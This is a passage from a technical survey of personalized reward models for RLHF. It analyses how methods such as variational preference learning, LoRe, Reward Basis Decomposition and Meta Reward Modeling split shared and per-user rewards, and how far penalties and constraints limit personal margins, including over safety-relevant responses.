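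In exchange, the guarantee allows for an error that more data doesn't remove. This bias term is zero if k common directions can represent the ideal weight changes of all users, and it grows as more of the variation between users falls outside the best k directions. The term scales with the fourth root of this leftover variation, so the variation has to shrink by a factor of 16 to halve the term. The guarantee for a single user has an additional term, which measures how badly the common directions fit that person. This guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose tastes differ from the average in ways that few others share. The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly with the weights and that policy training prepares for the worst plausible reward. The experiments measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, so they don't test this guarantee about policies.

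*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) goes further and shares both matrices. It treats a rank r adapter as a sum of r changes, each the product of one column and one row, and gives each user r numbers, one to set the strength of each change. With a rank 8 adapter, each user needs only eight numbers. This resembles LoRe's weighted sum, except that the weights apply to changes in the network instead of to scores.

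### A vector computed from the user's comparisons

P-RLHF and P-ShareLoRA learn each user's numbers through training, so a new user gets a personal reward only after more training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues avoid this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) by training an encoder, a network that turns a few of a user's comparisons into a vector z. They suggest that a new user could get a personal reward immediately after answering two to eight survey questions.

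A pretrained language model first turns each response in the user's comparisons into an embedding. The encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results across comparisons. The output is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each number in z. To score a new response, the method draws z from this distribution, joins it to the response's embedding and feeds both to a small neural network, the decoder.

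The method uses a distribution because a few comparisons leave a person's tastes uncertain. Calculating the exact probability of the recorded choices would require an average over every possible z, which is intractable. Poddar and colleagues instead train the encoder and decoder together to minimize an upper bound on the exact loss:

−log σ(r(x,y⁺,z) − r(x,y⁻,z)) + γ·KL(q_u ‖ N(0, I)).

This is an average over users, their comparisons and draws of z. q_u is the encoder's distribution for user u, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, and γ is the weight of the second term, which pulls each q_u towards a standard normal distribution.

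For their main language experiments, Poddar and colleagues simulated two types of user, one choosing the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, according to existing scores. They then removed the pairs on which both types agreed. In the remaining data, how much honesty counts depends on the user, so z, rather than the shared part, has to represent it. The architecture does not restrict which qualities z may affect.

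Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for many users. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced the reward with the average predicted probability that the user would prefer an outcome to others in the data. This puts every user's total reward between 0 and 1, but it doesn't keep users close to a common reward, since one user can still score an outcome near 1 while another scores it near 0.

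A network can also learn to ignore the user's vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this in data with four simulated types of user. The encoder gave everyone practically the same distribution at all three values of γ and with both language models they tried, and accuracy was no better than that of an ordinary reward model. This failure, called posterior collapse, happens partly because the decoder can predict many choices from the text alone, and partly because a vector with no information about the user reduces the second term of the loss to zero. Poddar and colleagues had reported a clear gain on a similar dataset with GPT-2, so the outcome probably depends on the language model and the data.

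Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. When the encoder worked, the mean of the imaginary user's distribution was roughly the negative of the real user's, but after a collapse the two means were the same. To prevent collapse, they add a loss term that favours opposite means. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same remedy and then refines each user's vector with 100 training steps while the decoder stays fixed.

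Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on models that receive a user's past comparisons as text in the prompt. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in this history, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The histories did improve accuracy on the training data, so the models were using them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on clues such as which questions the user had asked.

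Their own method writes the comparisons into a weight matrix without any further training for the user:

W_u = W₀ + η·v·Σ_j (k_j⁺ − k_j⁻)ᵀ.

W₀ is the shared matrix, k_j⁺ and k_j⁻ are the network's internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses in comparison j, v is a vector computed from the reward head, and η sets the size of each update. For a new response with activation k, the layer's output changes by v times the number η·Σ_j (k_j⁺ − k_j⁻)ᵀk. This number is positive if the new response, measured by these dot products, is more like the responses the user chose than those the user rejected. Reversing every label reverses its sign. Each comparison adds a term to the sum, so a long and consistent history can produce a larger change than a short one.

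### Distance from an ideal response

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model, an idea from psychology. Each user has an ideal point in the space of embeddings and prefers the response that lies closer to it. The point a_i is a weighted average of K prototype points, which all users share, and fitting a new user requires only new weights. In their Model A, a network f transforms the responses and the ideal point before the model measures the distance. The margin in favour of y₁ is then

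‖f(x,y₂) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(x,y₁) − f(a_i)‖².

Expanding the squares gives

‖f(x,y₂)‖² − ‖f(x,y₁)‖² + 2(f(x,y₁) − f(x,y₂))ᵀf(a_i).

The terms without a_i are the same for every user. The last term depends on the user, but it need not change in proportion to the user's weights, because the ideal point passes through f. In Model B, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the user's weights affect the score without passing through another network, so the reward is a weighted average of K functions, as in LoRe.

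### Why the offset does not reveal the change in reward

P-RLHF's user embedding shows the difference between these designs and an additive score particularly well, because Li and colleagues describe two ways to use it in a reward model. One is the soft prompt. The other makes the user embedding the reward head, in which case

r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀe_0 + e(x,y)ᵀo_i,

where e(x,y) is the embedding of the prompt and response. The second term is the personal part. Doubling o_i doubles it, and reversing o_i reverses it. Its effect on any margin is at most the length of o_i times the distance between the two responses' embeddings.

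With a soft prompt, the offset passes through every layer of the network before it reaches the score, and none of these rules holds. To see why, suppose a single unit computes max(0, q + 5o), where q comes from the text and o is the user's offset, and the reward is four times the result. Let q be 0.2 for the two-line answer about descaling a kettle and −1 for the ten-step guide.

| Offset o | Reward of two-line answer | Reward of guide | Margin | Personal margin |
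|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

An offset of 0.1 shifts the margin by 2.0, while an offset of −0.1 shifts it by only −0.8. Raising the offset from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the effect, but raising it further to 0.3 adds nothing, because the guide's reward then rises as fast as the other response's. The same offsets would have different effects on another pair of responses with different values of q. A large language model has many thousands of such units in dozens of layers.

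The nonlinear layers also let the user vector change how the model scores a response. Variational preference learning joins this vector, z, to the embedding of the response. A linear decoder would compute one number from the response and another from z, then add them. The number from z would be the same for both responses to a prompt and would cancel out of the margin, so the user's identity would have no effect on predicted choices.

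*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule that adds a linear function of the user's vector directly to the scores of options A and B. This adjustment is easy to inspect, but in the paper's formula it does not depend on what the options contain, so it could, for example, make a user more likely to pick A in every comparison. It can represent a taste only if the labels have a fixed meaning, such as A always being the more formal response.

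Finding the personal part in a nonlinear design requires running the model twice on the same text, once for the user and once for a baseline, and subtracting the second output from the first. For P-RLHF with a soft prompt, the two runs use e_0 + o_i and e_0. The baseline can be the average adapter B·W̄ for P-ShareLoRA, and z = 0, the centre of the standard normal distribution, for variational preference learning. When P-RLHF trains a language model directly, the personal margin between two responses is β times the change in their log odds when e_0 + o_i replaces e_0.

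Each pair of runs gives the personal part for one response to one prompt. Developers can repeat this for thousands of prompts and report the largest personal margin they find, but a prompt outside the sample may produce a larger one.

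## Can the shared part and the personal part be told apart after training?

People's choices alone can't separate the shared part from the personal part. Take any function g of a prompt and response, add it to the shared part and subtract it from every user's personal part:

r_u(x,y) = [r_0(x,y) + g(x,y)] + [δ_u(x,y) − g(x,y)].

The g terms cancel, so every user's rewards stay the same and the model predicts the same choice probabilities. More data would not help, because both versions fit any data equally well. We can only learn from the data how users differ from each other, since δ_u − δ_v equals r_u − r_v in every version.

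The function g may contain something important. In the bleach example, the shared part gave the warning a lead of 4.0 and the personal part reduced it to 3.2. An equivalent model has a shared lead of 0 and a personal lead of 3.2. If developers then limit personal margins to 0.8, the warning keeps its lead of 3.2 in the first model but only 0.8 in the second. For a new user who gets only the shared part, the lead is 4.0 in the first model and 0 in the second. How the model is split therefore matters when developers limit, remove or inspect one part separately.

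### Rules that select a split

One common rule, also used to split LoRe's weights, requires the personal parts to average to zero over all users. Adding g to r_0 and subtracting it from every personal part would make those parts average −g, so the rule allows only g = 0. Statisticians use this rule in many other models. In *Bayesian spatio-temporal analysis of the COVID-19 pandemic in Catalonia*, for instance, the effects of place and time could each absorb the overall level of infection, so the model requires each set of effects to sum to zero.

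A ridge penalty selects the split with the smallest total penalty, which in Reward Basis Decomposition makes the shared part a fraction of the average. A third option is to use an existing reward model as r_0 and freeze it. The personal part then includes changes that all users have in common, as it does with P-ShareLoRA's frozen weights.

Suppose three users have margins of 3, 2 and −2 between the same two responses. The rules divide these margins as follows:

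| Rule | Shared margin | Personal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Personal parts average to zero | 1 | +2, +1, −3 |
| Ridge with equal penalty strengths | 0.5 | +2.5, +1.5, −2.5 |
| Frozen base with a margin of 4 | 4 | −1, −2, −6 |

Every row adds up to the same three totals, but the first user's personal part favours the first response under two of the rules and the second response under the frozen base. Calling the personal part small therefore means little without specifying the rule used to separate it from the shared part.

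Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil (2005), in *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods*, showed that a ridge penalty of this kind doesn't need an explicit shared part. One form penalizes the size of a common vector and the distance of each person's vector from it. An equivalent form penalizes the size of each person's vector and its distance from the average. Both forms give the same predictions after training. These predictions differ from those of separate models, because the penalty pulls people's vectors towards each other. On data with 20 product choices from each of 200 consumers, the penalty reduced wrong predictions from 29.9% with separate models to 27.8%.

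Requiring the shared and personal parts to be at right angles to each other isn't enough to tell them apart. A taste that everyone has could be in every personal part and still be at right angles to the rest of the shared part. *Personalized PCA* (2022), which separates patterns common to several datasets from patterns specific to each, shows that the requirement is insufficient and adds a further condition.

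### Why a single basis function has no fixed meaning

Models with K basis functions have a second ambiguity, which remains even after a rule has fixed the split. Let V contain the basis directions and w a user's weights. For any invertible K by K matrix R,

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw.

Replacing V with VR and every w with R⁻¹w therefore leaves all rewards unchanged.

In the earlier example, the first user had weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and the second had 0.3 and 0.7. If we replace the two functions with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", the first user's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and the second user's become 0.5 and −0.2. The first user still gives the terse answer a reward of 1.6 and the chatty one 0.6. The users' choices fit both pairs of functions equally well, so it makes no sense to ask what the first function "really" measures.

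LoRe forbids this replacement because one weight is negative. Eldagla and colleagues note that their method loses identifiability because it drops LoRe's constraint. But LoRe's constraint does not always leave a single solution. In this example, we could make each user's complete reward a basis function. The weights would then be 1 and 0 for the first user and 0 and 1 for the second, which LoRe allows.

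This also makes it risky to compare users by their weights. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two users' original weight vectors have a cosine of about 0.6. After the replacement that LoRe allows, the cosine is 0, although neither user's rewards have changed.

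*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses this problem in linear recommendation models. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the two factors, each dimension can be stretched in one factor and shrunk in the other without changing the training loss. In an extreme case, this makes every item similar only to itself. Separate penalties on both factors leave only rotations free, which don't affect cosines.

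Reward Basis Decomposition penalizes products, so it leaves R completely free. Shenfeld and colleagues added PReF's ridge penalty because the weights or the basis scores tended to become very large and made predictions worse. The penalty still can't determine what each function means, because rotating everyone's weights doesn't change their lengths. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) shows that fixing all vectors at length one during training removes the freedom to stretch dimensions. A reward model trained this way could no longer use the length of a user's weight vector to record how strong the user's tastes are.

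*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends analysing quantities that don't depend on such choices. Eldagla and colleagues do this by reporting only the population direction Vw̄ and the users' directions V(w̄ + δ_u), which are the same for every R. When they need to interpret separate axes, they calculate the axes from how the users' deviations Vδ_u vary.

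### The pretrained head and the population direction

A small personal part keeps a user close to the shared part, but "shared part" can refer to two things. It can be the pretrained head, which is the scoring direction of the general reward model that supplies the embeddings, or it can be a population direction fitted to the new users' comparisons. Reward Basis Decomposition uses the population direction, and nothing in the training pulls that direction towards the pretrained head.

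Suppose the head gives the warning about bleach a lead of 4.0, but the population direction, fitted to comparisons that rarely involve danger, gives it a lead of only 0.5. A user's reward can then put the dangerous answer ahead by 0.3, even if no personal margin exceeds 0.8. The user's margin would differ from the head's by 4.3, and the personal part would account for only 0.8 of that difference.

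Eldagla and colleagues compared the two directions on PRISM and Community Alignment, with one fit per dataset. They also tested the population direction after removing its component along the head.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between population direction and head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Held-out accuracy of head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
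| Held-out accuracy of population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy after removing the head component | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Correlation with head's scores after removal | 0.55 | 0.08 |

As vectors, the shared head and the population direction are almost at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the cosine for PRISM is no larger than expected by chance. The users' own directions were similar to the population direction, so they were probably at about the same angle to the head. But the scores agree much more than the cosines suggest.

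The reason is that a cosine treats all directions in the embedding space alike, while actual responses vary much more along some than along others. If h is the head, v the population direction and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the correlation between their scores is

hᵀΣv / √(hᵀΣh · vᵀΣv).

The correlation between h's scores and v's scores equals the cosine between h and v if responses vary equally and independently in every direction. Suppose instead that an embedding has two independent numbers, and that the first has 20 times the standard deviation of the second across responses. Let h be (1, 0) and v be (0.05, 1). The cosine is only 0.05, but the correlation is 0.71, because the first number contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of variation to v's scores, as much as the second does.

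Something similar seems to happen on Community Alignment. The head component makes up about 5% of the population direction's length, but removing it cuts the correlation with the head's scores from 0.75 to 0.08. These figures imply that responses vary about 19 times as much along the head as along the rest of the population direction. Removing the component barely changed accuracy on PRISM, but on Community Alignment it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, more than half of the population direction's 6.9-point advantage over the head. Eldagla and colleagues, however, write that removing it didn't change accuracy, and conclude that the gain over the head doesn't come from the head.

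Researchers who predict decisions from brain recordings have the same difficulty interpreting weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a linear model may put weight on a source with no relevant signal because this cancels noise from other sources, so it multiplies the weights by the covariance of the recordings before interpreting them. Eldagla and colleagues calculated a comparable quantity for the preference data, the average difference between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses. Its cosine with the head was 0.43 on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment. The average difference was therefore fairly well aligned with the head, even though the weights that best predicted people's choices were not.

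Two fits can also differ as vectors but score responses similarly. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. On the second half's held-out comparisons, the first half's direction was right in 67.0% of cases and the second half's own direction in 67.2%. Random starting values explain almost none of the difference between the directions, since fits to the same data with different starting values had a cosine of 0.9999.

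The population directions from the two datasets differed more, with a cosine of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.61 between their scores. On Community Alignment, the direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices, fewer than the head did. A fitted shared part may therefore suit only the kind of users and conversations in its training data.

### What the alignment with safety shows

To find out what the directions reward, Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one quality, such as safety or fluency. For each of eleven qualities, they subtracted the average embedding of the low examples from that of the high ones and called the result a concept vector. They then measured each concept vector's cosine with each scoring direction, and compared the population direction's cosines with those of 10,000 random directions.

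The safety vector had a cosine of 0.42 with the head but only 0.03 with the population direction, and the second value was too small to distinguish from chance. The factuality vector's cosine fell from 0.46 to 0.035, which was barely above the random baseline. Taken at face value, these cosines mean that fitting the model to people's choices removed most of the weight it gave to safety.

But this comparison has the same problem as the cosine between the head and the population direction. For a scoring direction v and a concept vector c, the average reward difference between the safe and unsafe examples is

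vᵀc = ‖v‖ · ‖c‖ · cos(v,c).

A positive cosine means that the safe examples score higher on average, but whether their lead is large depends on how widely v's scores vary. On Community Alignment, the head's safety cosine is about 14 times the population direction's, but the correlations above imply that the head's scores also vary about 13 times as widely if both vectors have the same length. Relative to the spread of scores, both directions may therefore favour the safe examples by about the same amount. This estimate is rough because the correlations come from a fit to 200 users and the safety cosines from a fit to 941.

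The concept vectors are uncertain too. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples for six of the qualities from identical prompts, then compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine between the two versions was 0.67, ranging from 0.95 for creativity to −0.25 for repetition, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Vectors from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling noise was not the main cause of the differences. With the second model's vectors, diversity no longer exceeded the random baseline. A change of this size could easily eliminate or double an alignment of 0.03. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat the test for safety, so the stability of that vector is unknown.

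The safety vector also may not measure safety specifically. Its cosine with the vector for "values" was 0.98, so the two measure nearly the same thing. The head also had cosines above 0.4 with the vectors for helpfulness, factuality and diversity, so some of its alignment with safety may reflect a general preference for good answers.

None of this shows that the population direction is safe. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and the disagreements could be concentrated on dangerous requests. If such requests are rare in the data, this would hardly show in the overall correlation. Eldagla and colleagues did not test for it, which would require scoring safe and dangerous answers to the same prompts with both directions and comparing the margins.

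## How far do penalties, priors and norm limits shrink the personal part?

Without a limit, the personal part can fit any choices a user made, including accidental ones. A hard limit sets a maximum that no amount of data can exceed, while a soft limit penalizes large values but still allows them when the evidence is strong. Either kind can apply to a model's parameters or to its rewards. Most limits in these models apply to parameters, and their effect on rewards depends on parts of the model that training can change freely.

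### Penalties that pull people together

In *Regularized Multi-Task Learning*, Evgeniou and Pontil (2004) represented each task by the sum of a common vector and a task-specific vector, and penalized the squared length of each vector separately. If each task is to predict one person's choices, this is the split that Reward Basis Decomposition uses. A very strong penalty on the personal vectors gives everyone the same model, while a very strong penalty on the common vector gives each person a separate model.

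A year later, Evgeniou and colleagues showed that fitting many such models together is equivalent to fitting one model to all the data, with a rule for how much one person's data counts for another. We can derive this rule for Reward Basis Decomposition if we ignore the limit on rank. Every comparison has a relative weight of 1/λ_pop in a user's reward, and the user's own comparisons get an additional N/λ_δ, where N is the number of users. Eldagla and colleagues fitted 200 Community Alignment users with λ_pop at 0.01 and λ_δ at 10. Another user's comparison then has a weight of 100 and the user's own has 120, so the user's own comparison has only 1.2 times the influence, and the other 199 users supply far more comparisons. With PRISM's 1,029 users, the same settings give a weight of 203 to the user's own comparison and 100 to another user's, because the loss divides the personal penalty by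 the number of users.

Other researchers wanted most people to have no personal part. *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) models crowd workers' comparisons with a common ranking plus sparse individual deviations, which are exactly zero for workers who follow the majority. A penalty on the absolute size of a deviation produces these zeros because it subtracts a fixed amount from each estimate and sets small estimates to zero. A ridge penalty instead multiplies each estimate by a fraction, so everyone keeps a small personal part.

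### How a ridge penalty shrinks one user's estimate

A ridge penalty is equivalent to an assumption about how much people differ. Let a user's personal margin be d·φ, where φ is how much more concise the first response is than the second and d is how much the user cares. Before seeing any choices, we might assume that d follows a normal distribution across users, with mean 0 and variance s². By Bayes' rule, the most probable d after some choices is the one that minimizes

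Σ −log σ(margin) + d²/(2s²).

The second term is a ridge penalty (λ/2)d² with λ = 1/s². A strength of λ = 10 therefore corresponds to a prior standard deviation s of about 0.32. If the shared part scores two responses equally and they differ by one unit of conciseness, then under this prior about two thirds of users pick the more concise one with a probability between 42% and 58%.

Near its minimum, the sum of the user's losses is roughly a parabola. Its curvature is p(1−p)φ² per comparison, where p is the predicted probability of the first response. This is 0.25 when φ is 1 and p is 50%. If d̂ is the estimate without a penalty, n comparisons and a penalty of strength λ give

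d = 0.25n / (0.25n + λ) · d̂.

The second column of the table gives this formula's values for λ = 10. The third column shows the estimate for a user who always picks the shorter response.

| Comparisons | Share of the unpenalized estimate kept | Estimate after one-sided choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 71% | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3.36 |

A user with an unpenalized estimate of 1 would pick the shorter of two otherwise equal responses 73% of the time. After 10 comparisons, the penalized estimate is only 0.2, which predicts 55%. After 1,000, the prediction is 72%, so the penalty has almost no effect. (The exact solution for this user keeps one to four percentage points less than the parabola suggests.)

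One-sided choices have no finite estimate without a penalty. As with the simulated workers who always chose the shorter summary, every increase in d lowers the loss, n·log(1 + e^(−d)), so the estimate grows for as long as training continues. Even three comparisons can cause this. The ridge penalty restores a minimum where n·σ(−d) = λd. The estimate at that minimum still grows slowly and without bound as data are added, so the penalty is only a soft limit on the parameter.

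With several basis functions, the penalty shrinks a user's weights more in some directions than in others. In the matrix H that Shenfeld and colleagues compute for PReF, the sum over questions measures the evidence in each direction, and the term c·I is the penalty. If a user has answered many questions about length and none about warmth, the length weight keeps most of its unpenalized value and the warmth weight stays near zero.

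### Why the average amount of data matters in Reward Basis Decomposition

The loss of Reward Basis Decomposition averages over comparisons in one term and over users in another, which changes how the penalty works. If we multiply the whole loss by the total number of comparisons, the first term becomes an ordinary sum of losses. The penalty on each user's personal direction becomes

λ_δ · n̄ · ‖Vδ_u‖²,

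where n̄ is the average number of comparisons per user. For a direction with curvature c per comparison, a user with n_u comparisons therefore keeps a share of about

n_u·c / (n_u·c + 2λ_δ·n̄).

The 2 appears because this penalty has no factor of one half. The share depends on the ratio of n_u to n̄, so the penalty shrinks the personal part less for users who have more data than average. Doubling everyone's data leaves every share unchanged, whereas under a fixed prior it would bring every user closer to the unpenalized estimate. If the formula is reused for one new user alone, n̄ equals n_u, and the user's share is the same after 500 comparisons as after five. For the share to grow with the user's data, n̄ has to stay at its value from the original training.

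The curvature c also depends on the embeddings, because it equals p(1−p) times the squared distance between the two responses along the direction in question. With λ_δ at 10 and p at 50%, a user with an average amount of data keeps about 1% of a taste along a direction where responses differ by 1, but 56% where they differ by 10. Where they differ by 10, a user with half the average data keeps 38%, and one with four times the average keeps 83%. The penalty thus shrinks tastes the most when they are for qualities that hardly vary in the embedding.

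The penalty only weakly constrains the personal part along directions where responses vary a lot, and the pretrained head's direction is probably one of them. The correlations in the previous section imply that Community Alignment responses vary about 19 times as widely along the head as along the rest of the population direction. If the basis includes the head's direction, a user's personal part can change how far the reward follows the general reward model while incurring only a small penalty. A developer who wants to protect the head's judgments would want those changes to be penalized heavily.

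The penalty does imply a ceiling on the length of the personal direction once training has found the minimum. Setting δ_u to zero can't reduce the loss there, so

‖Vδ_u‖² ≤ (n_u/n̄) · ℓ_u/λ_δ,

where ℓ_u is the average loss on the user's comparisons with the shared part alone. For an average amount of data, an ℓ_u of 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69) and λ_δ at 10, the length is at most 0.24. But if the embeddings of two responses lie 40 apart, a direction of this length allows a personal margin of almost 10. Real personal margins are probably much smaller, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

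Validation accuracy also differed by only about 0.001 between penalty strengths, so Eldagla and colleagues had little basis for choosing one. They chose 10, the highest value in their tuning grid. In a later sweep, the personal parts made no measurable difference to held-out accuracy at any strength, including zero. A separate test shows that a part's length is a poor guide to its content. They randomly reversed the labels of half the comparisons and refitted the model. The shared weights kept almost the same length, 1.124 instead of 1.136 on Community Alignment, but the population direction now predicted choices no better than guessing.

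### What LoRe's weights allow

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, has no penalty in its published loss. It limits the personal part by requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. This hard limit on parameters also limits rewards, because a user's margin between two responses is a weighted average of the K basis margins and so lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every basis function puts the warning about bleach at least 3 points ahead of the dangerous answer, every user's reward does too, whatever that user has chosen. But a user with all the weight on one basis function gets a reward that favours the dangerous answer if that function does.

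This constraint is weak because training can make the basis functions arbitrarily large. In the earlier example, the terse answer beat the chatty one by 2 on brevity and lost by 3 on warmth, so a user's margin could lie anywhere between 2 and −3. Doubling every number in LoRe's matrix A widens this range to between 4 and −6, even though the weights still sum to one. The published loss doesn't penalize this growth, and when the choices in the training data are consistent, growth lowers the loss.

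For a new user, the limit is firmer because A stays fixed. If the user always picks the terse answer, the weight on brevity moves towards 1 and the margin approaches 2 but can't exceed it. With unpenalized signed weights, such one-sided choices can increase the reward indefinitely.

Results from Eldagla and colleagues suggest that LoRe's constraint on weights does little to prevent overfitting in joint training. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to the ridge penalties rather than the number of parameters. This is plausible because the two models use the same embeddings and have similar numbers of parameters.

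LoRe's released code also includes a penalty of strength α that pulls the basis functions towards the pretrained head. The penalty depends on the angle between each function's direction and the head, so it softly limits direction but not length. It applies to the shared basis but still limits users indirectly, because mixing directions with nonnegative weights can't produce one at a larger angle from the head than the furthest of them, provided they all lie within 90 degrees of it.

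This protection would fail if weights could be negative. Two directions might each lie 10 degrees from the head, on opposite sides. Their average points along the head, but a user with weights of +1 and −1 would get their difference as a reward, which is at right angles to the head. LoRe's two limits therefore work better together than either does alone. However, Eldagla and colleagues set α to zero in their comparison, a setting that matches the published loss and that they considered most favourable to LoRe's accuracy.

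### What a prior on the user's vector limits

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, represents each user by a vector z and pulls its distribution towards a standard normal one. If one of the numbers in z has mean m and standard deviation s, its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

The first term is a ridge penalty on the mean, so the prior is a soft limit on a parameter. But the penalty doesn't apply to the weights of the decoder, the neural network that turns z into a reward, so the decoder can still respond strongly to a small change in z.

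The encoder can't avoid the penalty by shrinking z and leaving the decoder to magnify it. With a mean m of 1 and a standard deviation s of 1, the divergence is 0.5. If the encoder shrinks both to 0.1, the mean's term nearly vanishes, but the divergence rises to 1.8 because the distribution is now much narrower than the prior. The prior limits how clearly z can distinguish users. For two users with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1, random draws of z often overlap. If the decoder gave extreme and opposite rewards on either side of zero, the training loss would be high for draws that land on the wrong side.

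This moderates rewards during training but sets no maximum. The penalty also does not apply when a new user arrives, because the encoder computes z from the user's comparisons in one pass. An unusual set of comparisons could produce a z far from any seen in training, where the decoder's rewards are hard to predict.

A strong prior can also wrongly suppress the personal part even as a user supplies more comparisons. A ridge penalty with a fixed strength has less influence as comparisons accumulate. But when Bose and colleagues gave variational preference learning more comparisons from new users, the users' vectors hardly changed and accuracy barely improved. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the prior and how much from the encoder. In the extreme case, the posterior collapse that Kim and Kim studied, every user has the same vector and the personal part disappears.

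### A learned starting point and one small step

Cai and colleagues limit the personal part by training it only briefly. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, starts every user at the same learned weights and then takes one training step on that user's comparisons. In their experiments, each user had two weights, and the step used a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit summaries.

They used Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, the estimate equals the gradient's own size, so each weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate. If Adam starts afresh for each user, no weight on PRISM can move by more than 0.001. This is a hard limit on parameters, and it works quite differently from a penalty. The comparisons determine the direction of the step, but a hundred consistent comparisons move the weights no further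 than one. (The paper's equations show a plain gradient step, which would grow with the number of comparisons.)

Whether the step matters for rewards depends on the two basis functions. If their margins for a pair of responses are m₁ and m₂, the personal margin on PRISM is at most

0.001 · (|m₁| + |m₂|).

To reach 0.8, the basis margins would have to add up to 800, so either the personal part is tiny or the basis functions are very large. Nothing in the method keeps the basis functions small, and the outer loop trains them to make one small step useful. Accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more comparisons, so the adapted weights probably change some predictions. A developer can't infer from the small step that users' rewards stay close together.

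When users can't move far from the starting weights, it matters whose tastes shape those weights. The outer loop gives more influence to users whose held-out choices the adapted model predicts badly. With the published settings, a user at the median loss gets a weight of 0.5, one whose loss is 0.5 higher gets 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 lower gets 0.27. This moves the starting weights towards users with unusual tastes, but also towards users who choose inconsistently, since both have high losses. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't enforce safety constraints and suggest adding some to the outer loop.

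### Uncertainty about a user's weights

Variational Reward Factorization, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, measures its own uncertainty but uses it for something other than keeping users with little data close to the average.

An encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution, and the method multiplies these distributions together. The resulting mean is an average that gives precise comparisons more weight. The variance falls as comparisons accumulate, so ten equally precise comparisons give a tenth of the variance of one. Each basis function also has a normal distribution, and the user's weight on function k is proportional to

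exp(−W_k²/τ), where W_k² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²)/D.

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, D is the number of dimensions, and τ sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest function. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they have the same hard limit as LoRe's. But the basis functions can again grow freely.

This formula doesn't pull uncertain users towards the average. If all the basis functions have equal standard deviations, the second squared term is the same for every k and cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A user with one comparison and a user with a hundred then get identical weights if their means are the same. If the standard deviations differ, an uncertain user moves towards functions with wide distributions, which need not represent average tastes. The mean is also computed without a prior, so if a user has made only one comparison,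 that comparison alone determines it.

Uncertainty does affect the training loss. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two basis functions with margins of 4 and −2. The user's margin is 1, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability is 73%. Variational Reward Factorization calculates the variance of the basis margins around their weighted average, which is 9 here, and uses the probability

σ(1/√(1 + 9π/8)) ≈ 62%.

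The less certain prediction weakens the training signal from such pairs. But the reward is still the weighted sum, so the margin used to rank responses or train a chatbot stays at 1. The variance measures how much the basis functions disagree, so it is zero for a user with all the weight on one function, even if that weight comes from a single comparison.

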